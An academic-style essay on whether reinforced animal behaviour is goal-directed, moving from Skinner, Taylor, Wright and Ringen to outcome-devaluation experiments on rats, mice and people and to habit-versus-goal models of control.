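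A history of reinforcement can also separate a goal from a side effect. Skinner discusses a puzzle in which someone flips a switch, lights up a room and thereby alerts a prowler. The puzzle is whether flipping the switch is the same act as alerting the prowler. Skinner first asks whether the appearance of light is reinforcing. If it is, light helps to explain why this person flips switches. Alerting the prowler has happened only once and has strengthened nothing, so it has no part in the explanation.

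### Moving the purpose into the past

The food arrives only after the rat has acted, and Skinner thought that people usually deal with this by inventing "a prior surrogate of a given effect", something in the present that stands in for the future result, such as an intention to get food or an expectation of it. He objected that this only postpones the question, because we then need to know why the rat expects food. The answer will eventually be that similar behaviour has produced food before, so he argued that we can solve the original problem by going directly to the past.

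Skinner thought Darwin had made the same move. Before Darwin, someone might have said that the purpose of a well-developed eye was to let the animal see better. Natural selection, he wrote, "moved 'seeing better' from the future into the past". Animals have good eyes because some of their ancestors saw better than others and left more descendants. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he had already written that reflexes and operants "raise the question of purpose for the same reason".

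Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, extended the parallel to cultures. A better way of growing food may begin with one person and a good harvest, but it becomes part of a culture because it helps the group solve its problems. In all three cases something varies, and the effects of the variants determine which of them recur. Only operant conditioning is fast enough to watch from moment to moment. Skinner also noted that species and cultures pass their traits from one generation to the next, whereas a reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that the individual keeps doing it. So a theorist who thinks that functions require reproduction must modify that view, as Garson does, to apply it to lever presses.

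Skinner's argument against surrogates is weaker than his parallel with Darwin. He is right that an expectation needs an explanation, and past pellets probably explain the rat's, but that doesn't show that the expectation has no effect. A baker might write down a recipe because it made good loaves, and a cook might later follow it. The good loaves explain why the recipe was written down, but the cook still relies on it. Likewise, past pellets could explain why a rat now expects food, and the expectation could explain why it presses.

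In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) describes another argument for leaving out the inner state that comes between circumstances and behaviour, which he credits to "methodological" behaviourists. If going without food reliably makes a child hungry, and hunger reliably makes the child eat, then we can predict the eating from the lack of food without mentioning hunger. This is a good point about prediction, but the dispute about goals is over what makes a rat's lever press an act done to get food. An inner state might be what gives the press that goal, even if we can predict the press without mentioning the state.

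Skinner also rejected the idea that animals and people store information about past reinforcement and look it up later. He held that they behave as they do because past consequences have changed them. That is surely true, but the change in a rat could be a new internal state that stands for food.

Skinner did allow for something like a surrogate in human beings. When a man announces, even silently, what he is going to do and why, the announcement may influence what he does next. Likewise, a poker player who consults a table of chances is doing something different from a player whose long experience has shaped the same moves. Skinner regarded the announcement and the table as special cases, so we shouldn't assume that a similar statement of purpose, hidden inside the animal, lies behind behaviour that experience alone has shaped.

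### Did Skinner explain purpose or replace it?

A theory of reinforcement might tell us what purposes are, or it might replace them with something else. Chemists went on believing in water after discovering that it is H₂O, but they stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning things had supposedly given off, after discovering that burning things combine with oxygen. If having a purpose is having a certain history of reinforcement, then the rat does press the lever in order to get food. If histories of reinforcement replace purposes, then it is a mistake to say this, and a science of behaviour should stop saying it. Only the claim that purposes are histories of reinforcement supports the past-success view.

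Skinner's best-known remark on the subject supports that claim. Critics often said that behaviourism could not deal with purpose or intention. Skinner replied in Chapter 4 of *About Behaviorism* that a stimulus-response formula has no answer to this charge, but that "operant behavior is the very field of purpose and intention". Earlier in the book, he lists twenty common statements about behaviourism that he considers wrong, including that it has no place for intention or purpose.

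Elsewhere Skinner seems to want to get rid of purpose. In *Science and Human Behavior* he proposed saying that a man behaves because of the consequences that followed similar behaviour in the past, rather than because of the consequences to come. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he remarked that careless references to purpose survive in physics and biology but that "good practice has no place for them". He put the point most plainly in "Selection by Consequences", where he wrote that the consequences of operant behaviour "are not what the behavior is now for" and only resemble the consequences that shaped it.

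A note on purpose in Skinner's 1969 book suggests two conflicting views within a few lines. Skinner recalls that the concept of purpose once had the place that reinforcement has now, which suggests that reinforcement replaced it. But he adds that nobody objects to looking for purpose in every human act and that "we are now in a position to search effectively", which suggests that reinforcement is what people had been looking for. He then describes a man who acts, later examines what he did and discovers his purpose. Skinner says the man "was not aware of his purpose when he acted", which seems to imply that he had one at the time.

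Most of these passages fit together if Skinner was rejecting two particular ideas about purpose, that a future result acts on the present and that behaviour must have a prior mental cause, while keeping the distinction between operants and reflexes that people mark with the word "purpose". The 1981 sentence is hard to fit with the rest. It may deny only that the press is for the particular pellet about to drop, since that pellet can't have caused the press. Even on that reading, Skinner doesn't say there that the press is for food in general, which is what a defender of the past-success view wants to say. The past-success view can use his account of how behaviour changes without depending on his opinion about the word "for".

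### Taylor's criterion and Wright's formula

The philosopher Charles Taylor, a critic of behaviourism, offered a more exact test in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He counted behaviour as directed at a goal if it occurs because it is required for that goal. That is, the goal will come about only if the animal does a certain thing, and this is why the animal does it. The requirement is a fact about the present situation, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. In the rat's box, no food will come unless something pushes down the lever, and this is true whether or not the rat ever pushes it.

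One way to apply the test is to change what the goal requires and see whether the behaviour changes too. In one of Pavlov's basic experiments, a dog salivates at a signal that regularly comes before food. As Skinner pointed out, the salivation doesn't produce the food, so the dog can't be salivating because food requires it. The rat's lever pressing, however, does change with what food requires. If the experimenter disconnects the lever and makes food depend on pulling a chain, the rat will in time stop pressing, and once it has pulled the chain a few times by accident, it will start pulling regularly.

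Taylor's word "required" is too strong, however. A rat can push the lever down with either paw or lean on it, so none of these movements is strictly required for food. In 1972 Larry Wright revised Taylor's criterion with this formula:

*S does B for the sake of G if and only if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G.*

Here S is the rat, B is pressing the lever and G is getting food. Pressing a working lever clearly tends to bring about food. The case of the pigeon that gets grain once in every 900 pecks is less clear, because almost every peck brings nothing. Either "tends" must cover effects that usually don't happen, or B must be the whole run of pecks.

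The part of the formula that begins with "because" excludes side effects. Pressing the lever tends to make it click, perhaps more reliably than it produces food. But if an experimenter oiled the lever to stop the click, the rat would presumably keep pressing, whereas if the food stopped, it would eventually give up. So the rat presses because pressing brings food, not because it makes a click. If the click had become rewarding in its own right, as sounds associated with food can, the rat might press less once the lever was silent, and there would be more reason to call the click a goal.

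The history of reinforcement explains how a press can occur because of a tendency, even though a tendency isn't an event. Pressing tended to produce food, so earlier presses did produce it, and the food made further presses more likely. Wright meant the formula to cover more than such histories. His "because" leaves open what connects the tendency to the behaviour, so the formula applies equally to a person who does something for the first time after working out that it will succeed.

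### Ringen and Porpora

Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, used Taylor's own analysis to defend Skinner. Taylor had assumed that all behaviourist research programmes share a mechanistic outlook. Ringen argued that Taylor's criterion clarifies the difference between operant and Pavlovian conditioning and gives "some (fairly restricted) support" to Skinner's claim about purpose. This is plausible because a law about reinforcement relates the rat's behaviour to what it achieves, while a law about reflexes can describe the dog's behaviour without mentioning what it achieves.

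Porpora (1980), in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, replied that explanations by operant conditioning are not teleological. Taylor's criterion requires the animal to act because of what the act will bring about in its present situation, whereas on Skinner's principle it acts because of what similar acts have brought about before. Past and future results usually match, since a lever that worked yesterday generally works today. But the pigeon with the disconnected tray went on pecking for hours after pecking had stopped being useful, which is what we should expect if past results controlled its behaviour.

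Someone defending Ringen could point out that operant laws describe rates of response over a period. How often a rat presses this afternoon depends partly on whether pressing produces food this afternoon, so the explanation does involve consequences that are still to come when the session begins. But no single press depends on its own result, because pellets that fall at two o'clock affect only the presses that come after them. If Taylor's criterion requires a press to depend on its own result, Porpora is right that reinforcement doesn't meet it.

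Porpora went further and argued that the principle of operant conditioning tacitly assumes a capacity for purpose, and that once we admit this capacity we no longer need the principle. One reason to suspect that the principle assumes purpose is that a rat that has learned to press a lever with its left paw may press it with its right. Food has made "similar" behaviour more likely, but the two movements are similar mainly in what they achieve. If the rat has to group its movements by their results in order to learn at all, perhaps it was already acting for results.

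This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't fully support Porpora's conclusion. Both movements push the lever down, so a rat that treats them alike may be sensitive to the lever without being sensitive to the food that follows. Natural selection could also have given rats a tendency to generalise in this way. Even if rats do have a capacity for purpose, the history of reinforcement still helps explain what an animal does. Nobody would predict 73,000 useless pecks just from knowing that a hungry pigeon can do what food requires. The number is less surprising once we know that the pigeon used to get food once in 900 pecks.

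Ringen (1985), in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, turned from Taylor's criterion to Wright's formula. Porpora had objected that the formula is ambiguous. Ringen answered that the ambiguity is useful, because it lets Wright's analysis handle counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis. He concluded that some operant behaviour can still correctly be called goal-directed, on Wright's analysis and on the parts of common sense it captures.

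### A lever disconnected this morning

A rat has pressed a lever for food every day for a month. An experimenter then disconnects the lever from the food supply, and the rat starts pressing as usual. Whether these new presses are for food depends on how we understand the phrase "tends to bring about".

If it refers to what a press would do in the box as it is now, the answer is no. Pressing doesn't tend to produce food this morning, so no such tendency can explain why the rat presses. Strangely, yesterday's presses would then have been for food and today's would not, although the rat has noticed no change and is doing what it did before. It would also follow that an animal could never try to get something by a method that had stopped working.

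If "tends" refers to what pressing has generally done, the rat is still pressing for food this morning, even though its presses fail. Pressing has generally brought food, and that is why the rat is pressing now. The past-success view depends on this reading because it allows an action to have a goal that is never reached. The reading also explains why an untrained rat's first press isn't for food, even if the lever works. That rat hits the lever by accident, and although the press brings food, the rat doesn't press because pressing brings food.

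The generous reading needs some limit, however. Suppose the experimenter never reconnects the lever and the rat still presses it occasionally a year later. Skinner reports obtaining extinction curves, which record responding after the food has stopped, as much as six years after a pigeon's training. Over a long enough period, most presses of the lever will have brought nothing. A defender can say that the behaviour still recurs because of the times it worked, however rare they were. That seems the right reply, but it relies on the "because" in Wright's formula, and the condition about tendencies then rules out very little.

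A third possible answer is that the rat is pressing for food because it still *thinks* that pressing works. Ringen conceded that the way common sense handles some of the counterexamples suggests a close connection between goals and notions like belief and desire, and that this could count against his own position. For example, when people explain why the useless presses of the disconnected lever are for food, they are likely to say that the rat hasn't found out yet that the lever is disconnected, and an animal that can find something out presumably had some view of it beforehand.

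What people naturally say about an action doesn't settle what makes it true, and in the rat's case the history and the supposed belief both support the same description. In a human example, they support different ones. During a power cut, someone who knows the electricity is off walks into the bathroom and flips the light switch. Flipping that switch has usually brought light, and that is why the person flips it now. On the past-success reading of Wright's formula, the person flipped it for the sake of light. But the person would probably say, "I wasn't trying to turn the light on, I just did it out of habit."

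A defender of the past-success view might answer that the movement was for light even though the person wasn't trying to get light. This explains why it feels like a mistake, in a way that a twitch of the hand wouldn't. But if a movement can have a goal that the person doesn't have, then showing that a rat's press is for food doesn't yet show that the rat is after food. An experimenter could test whether the rat's press is more like the flip in the power cut by making the rat stop wanting the food and seeing whether it keeps pressing.

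Coincidence raises a different problem. Skinner states the law of effect as a claim that food strengthens a response when the two occur close together, and he adds in brackets that the response *usually* generates the food. Suppose a timer drops a pellet every so often whatever the rat does, the rat happens to be turning in a circle at the time, and it then turns in circles more often. The turning recurs because food followed it. But turning has never produced food and has no tendency to, so it doesn't satisfy Wright's formula however we read "tends". It also fails the past-success view if that view requires earlier behaviour to have *produced* the result. A rat whose turning had worked the dispenser might look exactly the same and have learned in the same way.

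On the representational view, if both rats expect food to follow, both are turning in order to get it, and one of them is wrong. This seems the more natural description, but it isn't decisive, because the past-success view was meant to distinguish real achievements from lucky accidents and does so here. Still, the case shows that reinforcement alone isn't enough for a goal on the past-success view, since the behaviour must also have produced the food.

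In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi uses anticipatory classifiers to explain why Skinner's reinforcement learning looks purposive. An anticipatory classifier is a rule that reacts to a situation and also carries an expectation of what will follow. A rat with such a rule would not need full beliefs or have to reason about levers, but it would have an expectation that could turn out to be wrong when the lever was disconnected. That would be enough for some versions of the representational view. Whether rats have such expectations depends on experiments, because a simpler rule might also explain the pressing.

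### Selection as a third kind of process

In *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* (1993), Ringen argued that reinforcement and natural selection are neither mechanistic nor teleological. In a mechanistic process, such as the knee jerk, a present cause produces its effect regardless of what that effect is good for. Teleological processes, on this classification, involve a mind or a special life-force. In selection, many variants occur and their effects influence which occur again, without anything having to foresee the outcome.

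The classification matches Skinner's description of selection as a distinct kind of causation, found only in living things and in machines they make. It also helps make sense of his views on purpose. Ringen quotes a late statement in which Skinner again says that intention and purpose belong to the study of operant behaviour, and compares his treatment of them with evolutionary theory's treatment of "another kind of purpose". Ringen reads Skinner's hostility to mental explanations as a post-Darwinian continuation of Francis Bacon's complaint that final causes corrupt the sciences.

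The comparison with evolution doesn't settle whether a history of reinforcement explains purpose or replaces it, because people disagree about what the theory of evolution showed about purpose. Some think it showed that eyes aren't really for anything. Others, including philosophers who defend etiological functions, think it showed what makes it true that eyes are for seeing.

A process without a goal can produce things that have one, so Ringen's conclusion need not defeat the past-success view, even though it seems to fit badly with the claim that some operant behaviour is goal-directed. Natural selection has no goal, yet on the etiological account it gave hearts the function of pumping blood. Similarly, someone could accept that reinforcement itself has no purpose and still hold that the presses it produces are for food. Ringen's classification does rule out the shorter argument that these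 presses must be purposive because the process behind them is.

### What behaviour analysts now say about goals

Behaviour analysts are still divided over whether to talk about goals. Ramnerö and Törneke note that analysts seldom mention goals when explaining behaviour, because they associate goals with hypothetical mental causes. The main exception is work on management, where setting goals is a well-established way of raising productivity. Analysts do write freely about the goals of their own research and treatments.

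Reese (1994), in *Teleology and teleonomy in behavior analysis*, advised colleagues to avoid both terms. He defined a teleological explanation as one that places the purpose after the behaviour. A history of consequences comes before the behaviour, as does any trace it leaves in the animal, so neither is teleological. He also rejected "teleonomy", which biologists use for purposes built into genetic programs, because reinforcement isn't programmed in that way. But he thought the concept of purpose could still be useful if people don't treat a purpose as a thing. His argument against "teleology" depends on a definition that defenders of the past-success view don't share, because they want an explanation by purposes in which all the causes come before the behaviour.

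In *Teleological behaviorism*, Rachlin distinguished psychology that explains *how* a particular act comes about, using internal mechanisms, from psychology that explains *why*, using external objects and goals. He put Skinner's behaviourism in the first group, with physiological and cognitive psychology. He presented his own behaviourism as a development of Skinner's that belongs in the second. So two behaviourists who both avoid appealing to inner representations can still disagree about whether their explanations appeal to goals.

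Some researchers who start from Skinner's approach now think it needs mental terms. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* supports using patterns of reinforcement to study what people buy, but finds that they can't account for some continuities and breaks in behaviour or for the consumer's personal experience. The model therefore adds an account in terms of intentional states such as beliefs and desires, which goes beyond using "goal" as shorthand for a history of reinforcement.

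The fullest recent defence of goals from within behaviour analysis is Lazzeri and colleagues' *Teleological Properties of Operant Behavior* (2025), which builds on Wright's approach and combines it with those of Millikan and Garson and with Skinner's selection by consequences. They argue that talk of functions and goals implies neither causation from the future nor a refusal to look for causes. They think the core of such talk is the contrast between what something is for and what happens by accident. On their account, operant behaviour can have goals because of how its consequences have selected it. They aim to avoid appealing to the mental states that some earlier historical accounts used to explain complex actions.

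The 2025 paper differs only in emphasis from Lazzeri's *The Place of Ordinary Psychological Categories in Behavior Analysis* (2017), which reconstructs Skinner's arguments for keeping everyday terms such as "intention" and "fear" out of a science of behaviour. The 2025 paper shows how a behaviour analyst could keep one family of everyday terms without giving up Skinner's explanations, by treating "the rat presses in order to get food" as a true statement about why the rat presses.

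Lazzeri and colleagues also try to cover creative and new behaviour, for which there may be no earlier success of exactly the same kind. They draw on research into how reinforcement can make behaviour more variable and how people learn to relate things they have never encountered together. The relevant history then includes more than lever presses followed by pellets. This breadth makes the account harder to test, because with a broad enough history almost anything an animal does will resemble something that worked before.

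## The rat whose food has been made worthless: testing for a represented outcome

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets will come to dislike the pellets if eating them makes it ill a few times. When it next has access to the lever, it may hold back or press as before. Its history with the lever is the same either way, since every rewarded press brought a pellet it liked. If it holds back, something in the rat must connect pressing with those particular pellets. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation, and it provides the main experimental evidence for the representational view.

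### A belief and a desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out what an experimenter must show before explaining an animal's action by what it believes and wants. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome, which they counted as a belief, and on the outcome's present value to the animal, which they counted as a desire. In *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away* (1995), they described the requirement as "the rational interaction of an instrumental belief and a desire".

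Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe belief-like states as representing which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like states as representing which are most valuable. An experimenter can change probability and value separately. Disconnecting the lever changes how probable food is after a press, and spoiling the food changes how valuable it is. If the rat presses just as much after either change, its pressing gives us no reason to think it has the corresponding belief or desire.

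Heyes and Dickinson wanted strict conditions for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires because people give such explanations so readily, sometimes even for sunflowers turning to the light. Watching animals in the wild doesn't help much, because evolution has fitted their behaviour to their surroundings, so it looks rational whatever produces it. The way to test whether an animal acts on beliefs and desires is to put it somewhere its usual behaviour no longer works.

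### The chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, had done this with forty hungry chicks. Each chick stood in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick walked. For twenty chicks the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it just by walking further than usual. For the other twenty it moved twice as far. If the cup was 7.6 centimetres ahead and the chick walked 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres and the gap grew to 12.6. If the chick walked 7.6 centimetres away from the cup, the cup moved 15.2 centimetres in the same direction and ended up beside the chick.

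In each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and the other half saw all the surroundings move with it. The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it on 99 per cent of trials if it moved alone and 94 per cent if the surroundings moved too. When it moved twice as far as the chick, they reached it on only 35 per cent of trials if it moved alone and 22 per cent if the surroundings moved too. At the end Hershberger switched the tracking off, and every group then reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials. So the chicks that had failed could walk well enough and still wanted to eat.

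Heyes and Dickinson used this experiment as a test of belief. If a chick approached food because it knew what approaching achieved, a hundred trials should have been plenty for it to learn to walk away from the food instead. Hershberger was testing whether organisms work by negative feedback. The alley made the chick's feedback positive, much as connecting a homing torpedo's rudder backwards would, and the chicks behaved as he predicted. He took an ordinary approach to be an automatic way of producing "an intended visual perception". On his account, the chick did have an aim, but the alley reversed the effect of the movements that normally achieve it.

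Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's use of the experiment. They pointed out that nobody can test a claim about a single belief in isolation, because changing a background assumption can always rescue the claim. They also thought the proposed tests neglected animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. They suggested that getting food on about 30 per cent of trials might be enough to maintain a chick's belief that approaching the cup brings food.

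Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single experiment is decisive, but they had evidence against the suggestion about the chicks. A pigeon learned that a small visual signal came before food, and began to peck at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The pecking died out, since the signal no longer led to food. But once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food *without* pecking should not have made it start again.

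This answers the idea that occasional success sustained the belief, at least for pigeons pecking at signals. A chick could still be certain from hatching, whatever the evidence, that walking towards a thing brings it nearer. But such a belief would be very hard to tell apart from an automatic tendency to approach, so it's unclear what we would gain by attributing it to the chick.

The chicks are less of a problem for the past-success view. Chicks plausibly walk towards food because doing so generally gets them to it, whether the tendency comes from natural selection or from a few days of feeding. On that view, they were running to get food the whole time and failing. An onlooker would probably agree that they were chasing the cup. So their running could have had a goal even if they had no belief about how approaching works.

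### Spoiling the food away from the lever

To test for desire, an experimenter has to change what the outcome is worth to the animal. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In a separate stage, they gave the rats pellets and then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group got the same pellets and injections, but at different times, so these rats had less reason to associate the pellets with illness. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

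The test has to be run without food because Thorndike's law of effect could otherwise explain the result. A rat that pressed and got a nauseating pellet would press less the next time, since discomfort after a response weakens it. Without food, no press has a nasty result. Pressing declines during the test because it no longer produces food, but this happens in both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. The difference has to come from two things the rats learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad. On Thorndike's account, the pellet strengthens the connection between the lever and the press and then plays no further part, so nothing that happens to pellets later can affect the press.

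The illness might just have made the rats dislike the box, or working for food in general. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) ruled this out by training each rat to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned pellets and the other earned sugar water. They then made one of the two foods unpleasant and let the rat choose between the lever and the chain, neither of which now produced anything. The rats did less of whichever action had earned the food they now disliked. A general dislike of the box or of working for food should have reduced both actions.

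The amount of training mattered a lot. Adams (1982) gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before spoiling the pellets. In the test, the rats with 100 presses cut back, but the rats with 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were still good. This is strange if practice simply teaches an animal more about what its actions bring, because the rats with the most practice were the ones that ignored the pellets' value. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's present value. But long training doesn't always produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla's rats still took account of the food's value after extensive training.

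Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran both of Heyes and Dickinson's kinds of test on the same animals. Their 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After some initial training, the drink became available at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds. One group trained on this schedule for two days and the other for seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink one flavour freely for 45 minutes. On one day it got the flavour it had been earning, and on another the other flavour, to control for the effect of fullness. The mouse could then press the lever for ten minutes, but earned no drink.

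The mice with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. The mice with seven days showed no detectable difference. The experimenters then reversed the effect of pressing, so that the drink came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the clock. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. Longer training had therefore made pressing less sensitive both to the drink's value and to the effect of pressing. Mice with long training responded to both changes when the experimenters inhibited a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum. This suggests that long training adds a second way of controlling the press without removing the first.

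A rat can also fail a devaluation test because the experimenter hasn't changed what the food is worth to it. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of making a rat thirsty instead of hungry, which one would expect to change how much it values sugar water. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that this switch changes what rats do, provided they have already had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Apparently a rat has to find out by tasting what a food is worth to it in a new state. An experimenter who made the switch without giving the rat that experience might see no change in the action that earned the sugar water, and conclude that desire had nothing to do with the action.

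### A stored value and a calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows how one rat could hold back while another kept pressing. Suppose a rat keeps a single number for how good pressing is, and after each press it corrects the number by half the error:

*new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)*

If the number starts at 0 and each pellet counts as a reward of 1, it goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless while the rat is away from the lever. Because the rat isn't pressing, the number doesn't change. It is still 0.875 when the rat returns to the lever, so the rat presses.

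Suppose another rat works out the value of pressing each time it decides whether to press, by multiplying the chance that a press brings food by what the food is worth now. If every press has brought food and the food is worth 1, pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1. Once the food is worth nothing, pressing is worth 1 × 0 = 0, and the rat has no reason to press even once.

Model-free control relies on a stored value, while model-based control works the value out from what leads to what. Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science defines a model as a way some part of the world could be. The model here is that pressing leads to food.

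If presses still delivered food during the test, the two groups would differ after a single press even though neither was representing food. With the same numbers, a first press that brings no food lowers the stored value from 0.875 to about 0.44, whether or not the pellets have been spoiled. If that press did bring food, the value would rise to about 0.94 for a rat that still liked the pellets and fall to about 0.44 for a rat that found them worthless.

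A stored value such as 0.875 is a kind of representation, since it can be too high or too low as an estimate of what pressing the lever will bring. But it doesn't represent food, because it would be the same if the reward had been water, and it wouldn't help the rat find food elsewhere if the lever broke. If the representational view requires a state that stands for the *result*, a stored value isn't enough.

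The arithmetic doesn't explain why long training produces habits. After ten presses the stored value is already above 0.999, so another 490 presses barely change it. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, describe models in which both kinds of control operate and a further process chooses between them. In one model, the system with the less uncertain estimate takes control. In others, the animal uses its stored values unless the benefit of working things out justifies the time it takes. Such models reproduce the shift towards habit, but Zhang and colleagues say there is still limited evidence that the brain has a separate process for choosing between the two.

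Their own model does without one. The animal starts with some preference for each response, and the stronger the habit, the higher that preference. It then considers the things it wants, such as food or rest, one at a time, and its preference for each response changes according to how well the response serves them. The animal makes the first response whose preference reaches a threshold. A strongly habitual response starts close to the threshold, so the animal can make it before considering much.

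In this model a response becomes habitual just because the animal keeps choosing it, whether or not anything good follows. On Thorndike's account, by contrast, food strengthens the press directly, so a habitual press recurs because earlier presses brought food. If Zhang and colleagues are right, food made the rat choose to press at first, and the repeated pressing then formed the habit. Past success still helps to explain the press, but less directly. An action that a rat repeated only because there was nothing else to do in the box would become just as strong a habit, even if it had never brought any reward. So a defender of the past-success view could attribute goals only to those habits that success helped to produce.

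### Habits in people

People have habits, but psychologists have found it hard to produce them in the laboratory with the method that works on rats. The best-known success came from Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Their participants learned to press keys for two kinds of food, which they would receive at the end of the experiment. After one or three days of training, they ate one of the foods until it was no longer appealing. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that food, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

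Three later teams, led by Sanne de Wit, Eva Pool and Rani Gera, did not find this effect of training. Pool's team ran the study at several sites. Gera's team put people in a brain scanner, as Tricomi's had, in case the stress of being scanned encouraged habits. In both studies, most people in both training groups went on pressing for the food they had just filled up on. Pool's and Gera's teams concluded that the task creates habits so readily that one day of training is enough.

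Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they could have been earning it for later. Others might have thought that the experimenter wanted a high score, or pressed because the alternative was doing nothing. Participants did rate the food as less pleasant on average after eating it, but the average would fall by two points even if half of them lowered their ratings by four and the other half didn't change theirs.

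Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of food, and devalued one of the two outcomes by turning it from a gain into a loss. They analysed results from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. Most students adjusted their pressing to the new values, and the amount of training made no difference. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about what had changed. The team also reanalysed data from Pool's and Gera's studies, and found that people for whom the devaluation had worked less well seemed to act more out of habit.

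They hadn't planned these reanalyses in advance, and one of the predictions they had planned failed. They expected all the students to form a single group, but the best statistical description had two. Even so, they have a good case that much of the apparent habit in these studies wasn't habit. Calling it habit repeats the mistake made with the thirsty rats. Someone who keeps pressing because the snacks will be nice on the bus home fails the devaluation test, even though they are doing what the representational view describes.

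Another possibility is that people do form habits in these experiments but have time to overrule them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues trained people to make particular responses to particular images and then changed some of the pairings. People with more training were more likely to slip back into the old responses, but only when they had very little time to prepare. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' model, in which a habitual response has a head start.

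In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) examined whether time pressure would also bring out habits in a devaluation test. Participants chose whether a character called Sam contacted each of four organisations by telephone or bicycle. The right choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. After 1,440 training trials over six sessions, 29 people learned that Sam was bored with one kind of picture and that they should no longer respond to the organisations that led to it. Another 28 instead learned that two organisations had changed how they wanted to be contacted. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

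The two tests gave different results even though the training and time limits were the same. The groups were small, and one had to hold back a response while the other had to switch to a different one. Even so, the result makes it risky to treat slips under time pressure as a substitute for the devaluation test. In an earlier study by Pablo Martínez-López and colleagues, two measures meant to capture habit didn't correlate even in the same people.

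The tests also bear differently on goals. Zhang and colleagues mention a driver who turns onto the usual road despite knowing that construction has blocked it. If the driver is going home, they still want to get there, and it's natural to say that the turn was an attempt to do so by a route that no longer works. But someone who sets out for the park on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the road to the office wants nothing at the office that day. When people in the Sam experiment used an organisation's old method of contact, they were like the driver on the blocked road, since they still wanted the points. A rat that presses for food it has learned to dislike is more like the person on the way to the office.

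### Whether a habit has a goal

A rat that has been rewarded for 500 lever presses may keep pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat. On Dickinson's definition, its pressing isn't goal-directed, because it isn't guided by a representation of the pellets' value. The devaluation test was designed to detect what this definition requires, so failing it shows that the press isn't goal-directed in this narrow laboratory sense. Showing that the press isn't *for* anything takes a further argument. Heyes and Dickinson's claim was about when to explain an action by beliefs and desires, which leaves room for goals of some other kind.

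Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science argues that habitual actions are directed to the outcomes that built the habit. It adds that a habit can't be a combination of a belief and a desire, because what the habit makes an animal do doesn't depend on what the animal wants now or on what it now believes the action will bring. It concludes that beliefs, desires and intentions can't be the only things that direct actions.

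A defender of the past-success view can say that the rat's press is still for getting pellets, even though the rat no longer wants any. Similarly, a patient's immune system may attack a transplanted kidney that would save their life. The attack is still for destroying foreign tissue, even though the patient wants the kidney, because such attacks have destroyed foreign tissue in the past and that is why people have immune systems.

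But nobody would say that the *patient* is trying to destroy the kidney. Similarly, the habit can have a purpose even though the rat isn't trying to get pellets. The rat would leave a pellet in the tray if one came, so it's hard to see how it could have been trying to get one.

The day before the pellets were spoiled is more awkward for the representational view. The same rat was hungry, pressed a working lever, went to the tray and ate every pellet that came out. If 500 rewarded presses had already turned its pressing into a habit, the pellets' value wasn't controlling the press on that day either. The representational view then implies that the rat wasn't pressing to get food. A defender could reply that the rat went to the tray to get food, while the press was just a response to seeing the lever. That reply is consistent, but it splits up what looks like one activity.

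In some versions of the models that Zhang and colleagues describe, both kinds of control contribute to every choice, and their weights shift gradually during training. Many presses between the hundredth and the five-hundredth would then depend partly on what the pellets were worth and partly on habit. On the representational view, whether such presses are for food would presumably be a matter of degree.

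### Whether passing the test shows a belief

A rat that presses less after its pellets have been spoiled must somehow connect pressing with those pellets. Heyes and Dickinson describe this connection as a belief that pressing causes access to food. But a simple association might also account for the behaviour. Sanne de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, discuss theories that explain such behaviour by learned links between situations, actions and outcomes.

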